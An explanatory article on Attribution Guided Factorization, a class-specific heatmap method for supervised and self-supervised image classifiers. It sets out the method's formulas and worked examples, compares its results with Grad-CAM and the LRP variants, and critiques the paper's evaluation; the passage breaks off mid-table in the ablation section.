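# Attribution Guided Factorization: Gur, Ali and Wolf's class-specific heatmaps for supervised and self-supervised image networks (AAAI 2021)

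## What problem was the method built to solve?

Attribution Guided Factorization (AGF) marks the parts of an image that support a chosen class in an image classifier's output. Gur, Ali and Wolf, all then at Tel Aviv University, introduced it in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*. They posted the paper in December 2020 and published it in 2021 at AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence.

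AGF works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and produces a set of grids, or channels, whose numbers (the activations) record how strongly each filter responded at each place. The network then gives every class a score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An output such as "dog, 80 percent" doesn't show where in the image the evidence was. A heatmap is an image-sized map that scores each location by its relevance to the network's output. People use heatmaps to check that a classifier relies on the animal and not on the grass behind it, and as a starting point for programs that cut objects out of images.

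Gur and colleagues distinguish heatmaps of the pixels that most affect the classification from heatmaps of the pixels that belong to the class. A dog's muzzle may be enough to settle the classification, so the first kind of map can highlight only the muzzle, while the second should also cover the legs and tail. AGF produces the second kind, and it is meant to do so for any class the user picks, including one that the network ranked second or tenth.

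The method also covers self-supervised networks, which learn from a task built from the images themselves, without human labels. In one such task, a program rotates each photograph and trains the network to recover the angle. According to Gur, Ali and Wolf, nobody had yet used heatmaps to check whether such networks pick up localized features of an image.

### Two families of heatmap

Gradient methods rest on a quantity that backpropagation, the standard training routine, already computes: how much the logit of the chosen class would change if a given activation rose a little. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this quantity at a deep layer, normally the last convolutional one. Write $x_c$ for channel $c$ of that layer, $C$ for the number of channels, and $y^t$ for the logit of class $t$. The map is then

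$$\text{Grad-CAM} = \left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} x_c \sum_{h,w}\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial x_{c,h,w}}\right)^{+}$$

where $h$ and $w$ run over the rows and columns of the grid and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The inner sum gives each channel a single weight, which is large if more activity in that channel would raise the logit. The outer sum adds the channels together with those weights. A different class brings different weights, so a channel that responds to cat ears counts for "cat" and counts for little, or against, when the class is "dog".

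Grad-CAM's map is coarse because it comes from a layer with a coarse grid. Networks shrink the grid in later layers, and in ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid. When the map is stretched over an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32, which is too big to follow the outline of an ear. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM works much worse there, as Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Probe*.

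Relevance propagation treats the logit as a quantity to share out. It starts at the top with the logit of the chosen class, sets every other class to zero, and works down the network, dividing the relevance of each neuron among that neuron's inputs until it reaches the pixels. The best-known method of this family is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), from 2015. LRP has several rules for the division. The one that matters most here counts only positive contributions:

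$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(x_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{ki})^+}\, R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in the upper layer, $x_j$ is the activation of its input $j$, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight between them. Suppose a neuron holds 5 units of relevance and has two inputs, with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and 2. The inputs contribute 6 and 2 to the neuron's sum, or three quarters and one quarter of the total, so they receive 3.75 and 1.25 units of relevance. These add up to the neuron's 5 units, as the conservation rule requires: total relevance is the same at every layer, $\sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i$. If the second weight were −2, the second input would receive nothing and the first would receive all 5 units.

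LRP goes all the way down to the input, so its maps have the resolution of the image. However, they often look alike whichever class the user asks about. Two variants try to fix this by contrasting the target class with the others. Contrastive LRP (CLRP) computes one map for the target class and one for all the other classes together, scales the two to the same total, and subtracts the second from the first. Softmax-Gradient LRP (SGLRP) subtracts in the same way but takes its starting values from the gradient of the softmax, so rival classes with higher predicted probabilities count for more.

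*Relative Attributing Propagation* (RAP), by Nam, Gur, Wolf and colleagues (2019), instead addressed a problem they had noticed with LRP rules that track negative contributions. These rules tend to give the same spot both high positive and high negative relevance, and the two cancel. RAP ranks neurons by the size of their influence, then uses a uniform shift to give the weakly influential ones negative relevance. In its maps, the object comes out positive and the background negative.

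### Nearly the same map for the dog and the cat

Gur and colleagues tested whether methods were class-specific by giving the classifier VGG-19 images with two clearly visible objects and computing a map for each object's class. LRP, RAP and FullGrad (which adds up gradients from every layer) produced similar maps for both classes. Grad-CAM highlighted the right region as a blob. CLRP and SGLRP distinguished the classes, but their maps concentrated on edges and did not clearly separate the object from the background. Gur and colleagues compared the maps by eye on sample images, though several groups had already reported LRP-type methods producing similar maps for different classes.

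Gur, Ali and Wolf blame saliency bias, their term for the influence of strongly activated image features on a heatmap, whichever class it is meant to explain. If a picture shows a dog and a cat, and the dog produces far larger activations, any method that multiplies by activations will tend to highlight the dog. They give some direct evidence from a picture that the network labels "dog", where they used AGF to explain "cat" and looked at its components separately. The component computed from the activations also highlighted the dog, from layer 5 onward, and it differed from the gradient component mostly in such regions outside the class being explained.

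They go further and tie the bias to a well-known embarrassment for the field. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the top layer and working down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should fall apart under this treatment. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. The maps of Guided Backprop, a method that discards negative gradients on the way down, hardly did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network at all. (Part of the effect was a bug that froze the maps for the early layers, as a later group confirmed, but the insensitivity to the upper layers survived the correction.)

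Gur and colleagues present saliency bias as the underlying reason for such failures, which seems too strong. The explanation fits methods that multiply the gradient by the input, where Adebayo and colleagues found that the structure of the input dominates the gradient. But Guided Backprop doesn't multiply by the input, and theoretical work on it points to a different mechanism, partial reconstruction of the input image.

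A theorem gives a sharper explanation for LRP. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) write each layer's division of relevance as a matrix. Each column belongs to one neuron of the upper layer and lists the shares that its inputs receive. Running LRP through the whole network amounts to multiplying these matrices together and applying the product to a vector that encodes the chosen class. Under the positive rule, the matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, provided that the sequence converges to a matrix in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-1 matrix has the form $c\gamma^T$, and applying it to any vector $v$ gives $c(\gamma^T v)$, which is the fixed vector $c$ times a number. The choice of class can change only that number,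 and software removes this difference too when it rescales heatmaps for display.

Viewed as arrows, the columns of the first matrix all point into the positive quadrant and together enclose a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces these arrows with mixtures of them, which lie inside the old cone because no arrow enters a mixture with a negative weight. The cone narrows with each layer until it shrinks to a single direction.

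A made-up example with two neurons per layer shows how quickly the difference between classes can shrink. Suppose the relevance on the top two neurons is (0.8, 0.2) for "cat" and (0.3, 0.7) for "dog". In every layer, the first neuron passes 0.6 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.4 to the second, while the second neuron splits its relevance equally between them. One layer down, the first neuron holds 0.58 for "cat" and 0.53 for "dog". After another layer, it holds 0.558 and 0.553. The gap between the classes has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.005 in two steps.

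Real networks are finite and mostly convolutional, and their small filters mix only neighboring locations, which slows the collapse but does not stop it. On the classifier VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues used the positive rule to explain one picture twice, once for "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371. They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class over 200 test images. The similarity was very close to 1 (identical) for the methods that collapse and 0.4 to 0.8 for the rest. Allowing some negative relevance at the usual setting did not prevent the collapse. By their analysis, CLRP does not fix it either, because it subtracts one nearly identical map from another and displays the small remainder.

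The two explanations can both hold, and for LRP they complement each other. The shares in each matrix depend on activation times weight, so a strongly activated input gets a large share regardless of the class. Strong activations therefore help set the direction to which the product collapses. The theorem explains why the map loses class information, and saliency bias describes what the map shows instead. The theorem can't explain why FullGrad looked class-agnostic in the two-object test, because it does not apply to gradients. Sixt and colleagues also found exponentially fast collapse in simulated products of non-negative matrices, so the collapse does not require a salient object.

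The papers differ more over the remedy. Sixt and colleagues conclude that a method needs negative relevance to avoid the problem. DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with a reference value, has it and was the only modified backpropagation method to pass their test. RAP's results suggest that negative values alone are not enough. Its shares are all non-negative and its negative values come from the shift, but its maps still barely changed with the class. Gur and colleagues, who do not cite the theorem, added gradients and limited the terms that depend on activations.

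### What the randomization check can establish

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized the weight-randomization check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, a paper published at the CVPR conference in 2023. Their starting point was that Guided Backprop and several LRP variants do badly on the check, yet beat plain gradients when researchers blur the highest-scoring patches of an image and measure how far the class score falls. One reason is that noisy maps score best under the usual similarity measure. Two maps of random noise don't resemble each other, so the measure registers a complete change after the weights are randomized.

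The other reason closely resembles saliency bias. Randomizing the top layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, and large activations tend to dominate a sum even when its weights are random. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single neuron. By their formula, if one group of inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of matching the stronger one's positive contribution. They conclude nearly the opposite of what Gur and colleagues do, that a faithful map should keep showing strong activations because these still drive the partly randomized network's output. They advise using the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect, not to rank methods.

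This is a good defense against the randomization result. It is much weaker for the picture of the dog and the cat, where the weights are not randomized and the two classes depend on different parts of the picture.

Other work has also narrowed what the check can show. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the outcome depends on the task and the data. Guided Backprop passed on tasks they designed to control for this. A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive limits on LRP values that do not depend on the size of the network's weights, and suggest that this is why randomization affects LRP so little. But two very different maps can have values within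 the same limits, so the result doesn't settle whether LRP maps are class-specific.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) locates the problem more precisely by treating LRP as a distribution over paths from the output back to the pixels, so that the paths can be compared as well as the maps. After full randomization, the paths were as different as those of two unrelated random networks, but the maps kept part of their structure, with a rank correlation of 0.454 on one vision transformer (a newer type of network) and 0.341 for one LRP rule on VGG-16. So the backward calculation does depend on the weights, but much of that dependence is lost when the paths are added up into a map.

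### Are LRP maps class-specific after all?

Researchers still describe standard LRP as prone to class-agnostic maps, as *EVO-LRP* (2025) does in its review of the field. *CASE* (2025) casts some doubt on Grad-CAM too, finding that its maps for a network's two most probable classes were hard to tell apart. This test is harder than separating a dog from a cat in the same image, because a classifier's two most probable classes are often similar, and it may well use the same pixels to identify two breeds of terrier.

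Recent evidence suggests that the classifier is partly to blame. Gairola and colleagues froze a network and trained only a new last layer on top. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, depends on the probabilities after softmax, which stay the same if one adds the same amount to every logit. So one can add the same vector to the weights of every class without changing any predictions, but this does change the LRP maps. To measure this change, the group used mosaics of images from different classes and recorded what fraction of the positive relevance for a class fell on its own tile. Two last layers that gave identical predictions scored 65.7 percent and 11.9 percent.

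They then switched to binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalizes a shift shared by all the logits. For a self-supervised network trained with DINO, the LRP score rose from 52 to 92 percent. A map that stayed the same for all four classes of a two-by-two mosaic would average exactly 25 percent, so even at 52 percent, LRP as they ran it had not collapsed to a single map. The theorem still holds for the purely positive rule. But the standard ImageNet classifiers, such as VGG-19, were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so the last layer's training may explain some of the sameness that Gur and colleagues saw in other methods' maps.

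## How does it compute a heatmap for a chosen class?

AGF needs no extra training. It runs the image through the network once, keeps every layer's activations, and works back from the output to the pixels. At each layer it computes the gradient of a score for the chosen class, as gradient methods do, and a map of relevance, as LRP does. The sign of the relevance splits the layer's locations into foreground and background. AGF uses this split, along with the activations and gradients, to adjust the relevance before passing it back to the previous layer. In the final heatmap, positive values mark the parts of the image that support the class, and negative values mark the rest.

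Gur and colleagues number the layers from the output, so layer 1 produces the logits and layer $N$ takes the image as input. Below, $x^{(n)}$ is the input to layer $n$, $\nabla x^{(n)}$ is the gradient with respect to that input, and $\Phi^{(n)}$ is its final relevance map.

### The starting signal

Relevance propagation methods differ in the starting relevance they give each class. Suppose a network with three classes gives the logits 10 for "dog", 6 for "cat" and 0 for "car", and the user wants a heatmap for "cat". LRP starts with 6 on "cat" and nothing on the others. CLRP starts with 6 on "cat" and −3 on each of the others. SGLRP, from Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida's *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), starts from the gradient of the softmax probability for "cat". If $p_t$ is the probability of the target class, the target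 gets $p_t(1-p_t)$ and every other class $i$ gets $-p_t p_i$. Here the softmax gives "dog" 98 percent and "cat" 2 percent, so "cat" starts with about 0.018, "dog" with about −0.018, and "car" with almost nothing.

AGF also starts from a softmax gradient, but it first rescores all the logits by how close they are to the target's:

$$s_i = y^t\, e^{-(y_i-y^t)^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \sigma = \max_k |y_k - y^t|, \qquad \hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}(s)$$

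The target class keeps its own logit, and every other class gets a score between 61 and 100 percent of the target's logit, depending on how close its own logit was to the target's. In the example, $\sigma$ is 6 and the new scores are 6 for "cat", 4.8 for "dog" and 3.6 for "car". After softmax, "cat" has about 72 percent and "dog" about 22 percent. This rescaling is meant to stop the predicted class from dominating the explanation of another class.

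The formula gives the target the highest new score only if the target's logit is positive, since a negative $y^t$ reverses the order. It also treats a logit above the target's the same as one equally far below. If the target is "cat" and the dog's logit rises further above the cat's, the dog's new score falls and the cat's new probability goes up, so the gradient for "dog" is positive, whereas SGLRP makes it negative. This effect is large with three classes but should be tiny with a thousand, where nearly all the rivals score below the target.

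The first relevance map multiplies the input of the last layer by the gradient of the target's new probability, element by element:

$$\Phi^{(1)} = x^{(1)} \odot \frac{\partial \hat{y}^t}{\partial x^{(1)}}$$

### Passing relevance down in two ways

To move the relevance down a layer, AGF uses a general form of the LRP rule from the previous section. For a layer with inputs $X$ and weights $W$, input $j$ receives

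$$\mathcal{G}_j(X, W, \Phi) = \sum_i \frac{X_j W_{ji}}{\sum_k X_k W_{ki}}\, \Phi_i$$

AGF applies this rule twice at each convolutional layer, with different inputs. With $w^{(n)}$ for the layer's weights,

$$\mathbf{C}^{(n)} = \mathcal{G}(|x^{(n)}|, |w^{(n)}|, \Phi^{(n-1)}), \qquad \mathbf{A}^{(n)} = \mathcal{G}(\mathbb{1}, |w^{(n)}|, \Phi^{(n-1)})$$

The absolute influence $\mathbf{C}$ (in bold, because plain $C$ is the number of channels) counts the size of each input's contribution to a neuron and ignores its sign. The input-agnostic influence $\mathbf{A}$ replaces every activation with 1, so only the sizes of the weights matter. In the earlier example, a neuron with 5 units of relevance has inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 3 and −2, and the positive LRP rule gives all the relevance to the first input. Under $\mathbf{C}$ the contributions are 6 and 2, so the inputs receive 3.75 and 1.25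 units. Under $\mathbf{A}$ the contributions are 3 and 2, so the inputs receive 3 and 2 units.

Gur and colleagues include $\mathbf{A}$ because shallow layers respond to edges and other local features that carry little meaning, and a map that ignores the activations is less sensitive to texture. All neurons in a channel share the same filter, so under $\mathbf{A}$ they divide their relevance in the same pattern, whatever the picture contains. This makes $\mathbf{A}$ blurrier than $\mathbf{C}$ and the calculation less affected by sharp edges.

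All the shares in both maps are zero or positive, so $\mathbf{C}$ can be negative only where the layer above passes down negative relevance. Some of that negative relevance comes from the starting signal, and most layers add more through the shift described below.

The rule printed in the paper has a slip in the denominator. It sums the values of all the layer's outputs, but conserving relevance requires using each output's own value, as in the formula above. Suppose two outputs have values 3 and 1 and hold relevance 4 and 2. With each output's own value in the denominator, the inputs receive the full 6 units of relevance. With the printed sum, they receive only (3 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 3.5. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), a later paper from the same group, has the correct denominator.

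### Splitting the layer into foreground and background

The guided factorization corrects the division into foreground and background that $\mathbf{C}$ implies. It compares what the network computed at each location with the averages over the foreground and the background.

The idea comes from texture segmentation, which divides an image into regions of similar texture. *Factorization-Based Texture Segmentation* (Yuan, Wang and Cheriyadat, 2015) describes each pixel by histograms of filter responses in a window around it. If the window covers parts of two textures, its histogram is close to a weighted sum of their typical histograms, where each weight is the share of the window that the texture covers. Given the typical histograms, one can solve for the weights at each pixel and assign the pixel to the texture with the largest weight. *A factorization based active contour model for texture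 segmentation* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses such weights for images with one object and one background.

AGF replaces the histograms with the channels of a network layer. It divides the layer's activations by their maximum, passes them through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-v})$, and arranges them in a matrix $H$ with one row per channel and one column per location. The sigmoid makes every entry positive, which matters for the gradients because many of them are negative. It also compresses the activations. If a layer's activations are never negative, the entries of $H$ lie between 0.5 and 0.73, so the entry for the strongest activation is less than 1.5 times the entry for an activation of zero.

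The sign of $\mathbf{C}$ then puts each location in the foreground (positive) or the background (zero or negative). $\mathbf{C}$ has a value for every channel, whereas this step needs one per location. The paper doesn't say how to combine them, but adding up the channels is the natural reading. Averaging the columns of $H$ on each side gives two typical feature vectors, which form the matrix $Z = [Z_b \; Z_f]$. Least squares finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to each location's own features, and negative weights become zero:

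$$\beta = \begin{bmatrix}\beta_b \\ \beta_f\end{bmatrix} = \left((Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top H\right)^+, \qquad \mathcal{F} = \beta_f - \beta_b$$

A small made-up case shows what this does. A layer has two channels and five locations, and $\mathbf{C}$ is positive only at the first two. The foreground mean is (0.70, 0.50) and the background mean is (0.55, 0.60). With two channels and two typical vectors, least squares reduces to solving two equations exactly. For the fifth location they are

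$$0.70\,\beta_f + 0.55\,\beta_b = 0.65, \qquad 0.50\,\beta_f + 0.60\,\beta_b = 0.50$$

which give $\beta_f \approx 0.79$ and $\beta_b \approx 0.17$. The other locations work in the same way:

| Location | Values after the sigmoid | Side according to **C** | Foreground weight | Background weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.73, 0.50) | foreground | 1.12 | 0 (was −0.10) | 1.12 |
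| 2 | (0.67, 0.50) | foreground | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.60) | background | 0 (was −0.21) | 1.17 | −1.17 |
| 4 | (0.50, 0.70) | background | 0 (was −0.59) | 1.66 | −1.66 |
| 5 | (0.65, 0.50) | background | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

(The differences come from unrounded weights.) The fifth location started in the background but ends up in the foreground because only its first channel is active, as at locations 1 and 2. It moves even though its own values pulled the background mean toward the foreground. If the chosen class is "cat" and relevance has reached the ears but missed the tail, the factorization can recover the tail, provided the network represents the two similarly. Likewise, if most locations with positive relevance lie on a dog, the factorization will fill in the rest of the dog.

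AGF carries out this procedure once for the activations and once for the gradients, using the same split, and keeps only the positive part of each result:

$$\mathbf{F}_x = \mathcal{F}(x, \mathbf{C})^+, \qquad \mathbf{F}_{\nabla x} = \mathcal{F}(\nabla x, \mathbf{C})^+$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ includes the division by the maximum and the sigmoid. In the example, the first four columns of calculation give the map 1.12, 0.77, 0, 0 and 0.62.

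This calculation is only one step of a non-negative matrix factorization, although Gur and colleagues call it by that name. Yuan and colleagues had to find both the typical features and the weights. After setting negative weights to zero, they recomputed each from the other, starting with the features, for up to 50 rounds. AGF takes its typical features from the relevance map and solves for the weights once. This takes little computation, but it makes the result depend on the initial split. The formula also fails if all the locations fall on one side of the split, because one of the means is then undefined.

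### Adding the other evidence

One more map multiplies activations by gradients at each location and averages over the channels:

$$\mathbf{M} = \mathcal{N}_{\max}\left(\left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_c x_c \odot \nabla x_c\right)^+\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_{\max}$ divides a map by its largest value. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid. $\mathbf{M}$ uses the gradient at each location, so the same channel can count for the class in one corner of the picture and against it in another.

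AGF now collects everything except $\mathbf{C}$ into a residual:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{F}_{\nabla x} + \frac{\mathbf{F}_x + \mathbf{M}}{1+\exp(-\mathbf{C})}$$

The fraction explicitly corrects for saliency bias. $\mathbf{F}_x$ and $\mathbf{M}$ are the most susceptible to this bias because both depend directly on the activations. Dividing them by $1+\exp(-\mathbf{C})$ is the same as multiplying them by a sigmoid of $\mathbf{C}$, so they keep 95 percent of their value where $\mathbf{C}$ is 3, half where it is 0, and 5 percent where it is −3. The gradient factorization and the input-agnostic map are not scaled.

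This correction is only as good as $\mathbf{C}$, which also depends on the activations. If the dog's region has strong activations, it receives a large share of the relevance that reaches that part of the image. If that relevance is negative, the dog's region becomes more negative and the sigmoid suppresses it further. If it is positive, the region gains relevance and the sigmoid lets the other two terms through. The result therefore depends heavily on correct signs in the upper layers, where the starting signal has the most influence.

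### Restoring the total

$\mathbf{C}$ already contains all the relevance that came from the layer above, so adding the residual breaks the conservation rule. AGF repairs this with a uniform shift, which subtracts the residual's total in equal parts:

$$\Phi^{(n)} = \mathbf{C}^{(n)} + \mathbf{r}^{(n)} - \frac{\sum \mathbf{r}^{(n)}}{\text{number of non-zero entries of } \mathbf{C}^{(n)}}$$

Suppose $\mathbf{C}$ is (3, 0.5, 0, 2.5) over four neurons, for a total of 6, and the residual is (2, 0, 0, 1), for a total of 3. The method adds the residual to $\mathbf{C}$, then subtracts that 3 evenly from the three non-zero entries of $\mathbf{C}$, 1 from each. The result is (4, −0.5, 0, 2.5), which still totals 6. The second neuron is now negative because it had little relevance and its residual was zero. It passes negative relevance to its inputs at the next layer down, which pushes them toward the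 background.

The shift comes from RAP, where the surplus has a different source. In RAP, Nam and colleagues pass each neuron's relevance down through its positive contributions, then send more through the negative ones, so the lower layer receives too much relevance. They subtract the surplus evenly from the activated neurons and leave the others at zero. AGF needs the same restriction to activated neurons, because its printed formula, read literally, subtracts the 1 from all four entries in the example, which would give (4, −0.5, −1, 2.5) and a total of 5.

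AGF repeats these steps at each convolutional layer until the relevance reaches the image. Neurons in fully connected layers, which come at the end of networks such as VGG-19, have no position in the image and so can't form a foreground and a background. After the starting signal, AGF therefore passes relevance through these layers with $\mathbf{C}$ alone, except at the layer that receives the convolutional output as one long list of numbers. There it folds the list back into its original grid and uses $\mathbf{M}$ as the whole residual, followed by the shift.

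The user chooses only the class. Gur and colleagues say AGF has no tunable parameters because of the repeated normalization, which lets them add the maps without setting weights. By contrast, the version of LRP that tracks negative contributions requires choosing how heavily to count them. AGF still has some built-in choices, such as equal weights for the terms of the residual, but they are the same for every network and image.

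### When the network has no classes

A self-supervised network has no output called "cat". It does have a classifier for its training task, whose outputs might be rotation angles or groups of similar images that the training procedure formed by itself. One could explain the top output of that classifier directly, but Gur and colleagues first compare the image with its closest relative. Write the network as a feature extractor $\phi_F$ followed by a linear classifier $\phi_\tau$. Their second algorithm then has four steps:

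1. Compute the image's feature vector, $L_I = \phi_F(I)$, and find the most similar feature vector, $L_N$, in a set of other images.
2. Subtract it to get $S_I = L_I - L_N$.
3. Pass the difference through the training task's classifier, $v = \phi_\tau(S_I)$, and take the output with the highest value as the target $t$.
4. Run the main algorithm for target $t$, using $v$ as the logits and the original image's own activations everywhere else.

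The subtraction is meant to emphasize what is unique to the image. If two photographs both show grass, the features for grass largely cancel, and the classifier responds to what remains. But the nearest neighbor of a dog photograph may well be another dog photograph, and then some of the dog's features cancel too. The heatmap therefore shows which parts of the image support the output that best distinguishes the image from its neighbor, which is narrower than what it shows in the supervised case.

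The paper's main text subtracts the neighbor's logits from the image's, while its algorithm subtracts the features and then computes logits. For a linear classifier $\phi_\tau(z) = Vz + b$, the first gives $V(L_I - L_N)$ and the second gives $V(L_I - L_N) + b$. The bias term $b$ is the only difference, but it can change the target when the leading outputs are close.

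## How did it compare with Grad-CAM and LRP variants, with and without labels?

AGF has the best score in every column of Gur, Ali and Wolf's main comparison. It leads the runner-up by only 0.2 points in one column and by 4.4 in another. The runner-up is RAP, Grad-CAM or SGLRP, depending on the test.

The negative perturbation test measures how accurate a classifier remains when the pixels that a heatmap scores lowest are masked. Gur and colleagues computed heatmaps for VGG-19 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked a growing share of each image, starting with the lowest-scored pixels, and recorded the network's accuracy at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a map scores well if accuracy stays high as more of the image is masked. They ran the test once with maps for the predicted class and once with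 maps for the true class.

The segmentation tests compare heatmaps with annotated outlines of objects. For ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 images from 445 categories, the group made heatmaps for VGG-19's top prediction. For PASCAL VOC 2012, which covers 20 kinds of object, they trained a classifier that can give an image several labels, and they made a heatmap for each label with a probability above 0.5. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that a map correctly marks as object or background. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

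| Method | Perturbation, predicted class | Perturbation, true class | ImageNet-Seg. pixel accuracy | ImageNet-Seg. mAP | VOC pixel accuracy | VOC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 | 79.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 45.9 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 39.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM, 4 layers earlier | 29.9 | 30.9 | 65.5 | 61.6 | 18.4 | 44.5 |
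| Grad-CAM, 8 layers earlier | 16.0 | 16.5 | 50.5 | 51.1 | 17.2 | 43.4 |
| SGLRP | 29.9 | 32.4 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 73.1 | 32.6 |
| CLRP | 29.8 | 31.6 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 72.8 | 37.9 |
| LRP | 26.8 | 26.8 | 74.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 40.8 |

### What the perturbation scores can support

On this test, AGF is clearly better than LRP, CLRP and SGLRP, but only slightly better than RAP and Grad-CAM. For the predicted class, its lead over RAP is too small to mean much, and the paper gives no error bars.

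The true-class version is more relevant to AGF's main claim, that its maps are class-specific. When the network classifies an image correctly, the predicted-class and true-class maps are identical, so any change in the score comes from images it gets wrong. On those images, a class-specific map leaves the evidence for the true class until last, and the network may switch to the right answer as the competing evidence is removed. Gur and colleagues therefore expect scores to rise for class-specific methods and stay the same for class-agnostic ones. RAP and LRP do stay the same. AGF gains 1.1 points, but Grad-CAM gains 1.6, CLRP 1.8 and SGLRP 2.5. CLRP and SGLRP had more room to improve because they started from much lower scores, but that hardly explains Grad-CAM's larger gain. By the paper's own measure, AGF is class-specific, but there is no sign that it is more so than the older methods.

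Masking itself also has a problem. In *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, Nam and Lee (2022) argue that scattered noise disturbs a network more than the loss of one compact region. In their example, VGG-16 correctly labeled a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey. The label stayed the same when they erased the 4,000 pixels that RAP scored highest, which clustered on the face, but changed to "shower cap" when they erased 4,000 random pixels.

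Nam and Lee's example removes the highest-scored pixels, but the same weakness should affect the negative test. With a grainy map, the test removes small patches all over the object early on, whereas with a smooth map it removes large areas of background first. This would favor AGF, RAP and Grad-CAM over Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which average gradients over many versions of the image and scored only 10.4 and 12.0 for the predicted class. It is unclear how much of AGF's score comes from smoothness, because the paper has no control such as a smooth blob in the middle of every image.

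Gur and colleagues also left out the companion test, which masks the most relevant pixels first and looks for a fast drop in accuracy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking LRP maps with both insertion and deletion of pixels, with ROAR, which retrains the network on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it, and for consistency across architectures and datasets. The AGF paper shows sample heatmaps for ResNet-50, but its main perturbation scores are for VGG-19 only. It also doesn't report a weight-randomization check, even though it attributes other methods' failures on that check to saliency bias.

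### Does AGF outline objects better?

The segmentation results are stronger evidence for AGF, at least for its stated aim of marking all the pixels that belong to a class. On ImageNet-Segmentation, it beats Grad-CAM by 13.4 points of pixel accuracy and 14.3 of mAP. It beats RAP by only 1.1 and 3.0, but this dataset gives class-specific methods little advantage because it requires a map for just one class per image. LRP scores about 20 points higher in pixel accuracy than CLRP and SGLRP, two variants meant to improve on it. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) suggests that these variants remove too many of the pixels that also support other classes, sometimes removing the whole object.

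PASCAL VOC is a better test of class-specificity because one picture can need several different maps. There, AGF's lead over RAP grows to 4.7 points in pixel accuracy and 6.3 points in mAP. This is probably the paper's best numerical evidence that AGF separates classes usefully.

However, the pixel accuracies depend on the threshold used to turn a heatmap into an outline. Gur and colleagues thresholded signed maps at zero and each positive-only map at its own mean. Suppose an object covers the first three of five pixels, and a map scores the five pixels 10, 2, 2, 0 and 0. A threshold of zero marks all three object pixels, but a threshold at the mean, 2.8, marks only the first. Positive-only maps with a strong peak, which Grad-CAM often produces, can lose much of the object this way.

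Cutting at zero does not help every signed method. The version of LRP that tracks negative contributions is also signed, but it got just 29.6 percent on ImageNet-Segmentation. Cutting at zero suits AGF and RAP because their uniform shift pushes weak relevance below zero.

Grad-CAM's results at earlier layers suggest that the cut matters a lot. On VOC, moving Grad-CAM four layers earlier reduced its pixel accuracy from 52.6 to 18.4 but raised its mAP from 41.7 to 44.5. Average precision normally considers every possible cut, so the finer map seems to have ranked the pixels better, but its mean was a poor place to cut. AGF's lead in mAP over this version of Grad-CAM is only 1.4 points. The large gap on ImageNet-Segmentation remains, since earlier layers did not help Grad-CAM there.

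Rao (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, points out that comparing methods at different layers skews the result, and compares all methods at the same layers. Gur and colleagues partly corrected for this by applying Grad-CAM at a layer closer to the input. They did not test AGF stopped at the last convolutional layer, which would show how much of its advantage comes from resolution alone.

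Overlap with an outline also can't establish that the network used the pixels inside it. If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, an accurate heatmap should highlight the grass, and it would score poorly on this test. No dataset records which pixels a network relied on. Rao avoids this problem by controlling which parts of the input can influence the output, so that relevance anywhere else is certainly wrong. Gur and colleagues ran no test of this kind.

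### Which parts of the method earn their place

The group also removed parts of AGF one at a time and repeated the perturbation test for the predicted class:

| Version | Score |
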